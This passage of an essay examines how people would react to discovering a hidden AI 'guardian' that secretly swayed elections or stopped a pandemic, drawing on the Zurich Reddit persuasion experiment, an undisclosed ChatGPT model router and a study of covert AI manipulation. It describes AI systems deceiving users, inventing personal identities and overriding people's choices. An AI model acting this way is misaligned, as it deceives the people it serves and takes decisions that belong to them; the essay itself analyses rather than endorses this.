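The election guardian would also damage trust in every government that won with its help, and in the judges those governments appointed and the treaties they signed. Citizens could argue, as Baltic politicians did about joining the Soviet Union, that consent obtained by improper means was invalid. The lives saved would not answer this complaint, because voters were supposed to decide for themselves how much risk of war to accept. It would also be hard to show that the war would have happened, because nobody could rerun the elections without the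 guardian, whereas scientists could test a sample of the terrorists' virus.

This suggests that good intentions protect a guardian much better when it has prevented an attack than when it has overruled people's choices. But people would also judge the pandemic guardian by what it could have done, and an AI that could reach inside a secret laboratory could presumably influence an election too. Authentic records would show that it had stopped the virus, but they might leave out other interventions. Unless people could rule those out, some would treat the pandemic guardian much like the election guardian.

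The timing of the disclosure would matter as well. If the pandemic guardian revealed itself a week after stopping the attack, it could say that secrecy had been necessary to catch the terrorists. If it waited thirty years, that excuse would justify only the first week of secrecy. People would ask why it hadn't warned them how easy such a virus was to make, so that they could improve their defenses.

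### Covert AI influence that came to light

People have discovered AI systems that were secretly influencing them on a small scale, though no one has discovered a superintelligent guardian. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post opinions and ask others to challenge them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. Its invented characters included a rape victim and a trauma counselor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

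*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that 17% of the AI's comments earned a delta when it saw only the post. The rate was 18% when the AI also had another AI's guesses about the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's earlier posts. Ordinary human comments earned a delta about 3% of the time. A delta shows that the post's author found an argument convincing, but it doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted.

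According to the summary, no member ever raised the concern that an AI had written these comments, either. Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters therefore detected something that people missed, though it may have been signs of spam rather than of AI. The researchers revealed the secret themselves when they told the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the members on April 26.

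The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study and said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators were not satisfied and complained to the university. One of them told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, but that manipulating its members was "a line we cannot accept being crossed". Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

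The Reddit case supports the claim that a good purpose doesn't prevent anger, but it is weaker evidence that distrust lasts or spreads. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), but nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after the experiment. A Retraction Watch reader thought the members' trust had been misplaced from the start. People also had someone to hold responsible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, whereas a guardian would have no employer to complain to.

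The second case is closer to a guardian because the AI's maker acted to protect people from harm. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved some ChatGPT conversations to a different model when they touched on sensitive or emotional topics. On September 2, it had announced a version of this for people in "acute distress". But *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that users discovered on September 27 that the system was also redirecting other messages to a model the company had not described. They found it in technical data, so this was a discovery by traces.

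The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system worked message by message and was meant to handle such topics "with extra care" (quoted in Willison 2025). ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked, but The Decoder noted that the switch became obvious only to those who did. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that users could not turn the system off. One user complained of "silent overrides" and said that adults deserved to choose their own model.

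Some of this anger was about losing a favorite model, and an open announcement would have caused it too. But in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user attached to the older GPT-4o objected that ChatGPT still displayed that model's name while the newer GPT-5 was answering. The user was willing to accept GPT-5, but wrote, "I have the right to know who I'm talking to." For this person at least, the concealment was a separate offense. Angry posts can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed, or whether any stopped using it.

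*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) measured such reactions more carefully, in an experiment where 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI that was secretly trying to move them toward a harmful belief. For about half of them, the screen began flagging the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden aims after three exchanges. On a 0-to-100 scale, people without the flags moved 15.3 points toward the belief, and people with them moved 3.3.

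The flags damaged trust in the AI's motives more than trust in its ability. People who saw them rated its good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among those who did not. Their ratings were 0.85 standard deviations lower for how ethical the AI seemed and 0.52 lower for how capable it seemed. People who discovered a hidden guardian might likewise still think it powerful but doubt that it meant well, which could be more frightening than thinking it incompetent.

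Late exposure also worked less well than early exposure. When the researchers told everyone at the end what the AI had been trying to do, those who hadn't known thought less of its advice, but they still rated it higher than people who had seen the flags during the conversation did. People might similarly keep some of the opinions a hidden guardian had given them, even after they discovered it.

Because the AI in this experiment had a harmful aim, the results don't show how people would treat one that had lied for their benefit. Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups, as one would expect if distrust spreads from one AI to others. But Smith and colleagues had no group that talked to an honest assistant, so answering half an hour of questions about AI and trust could have caused some of the fall.
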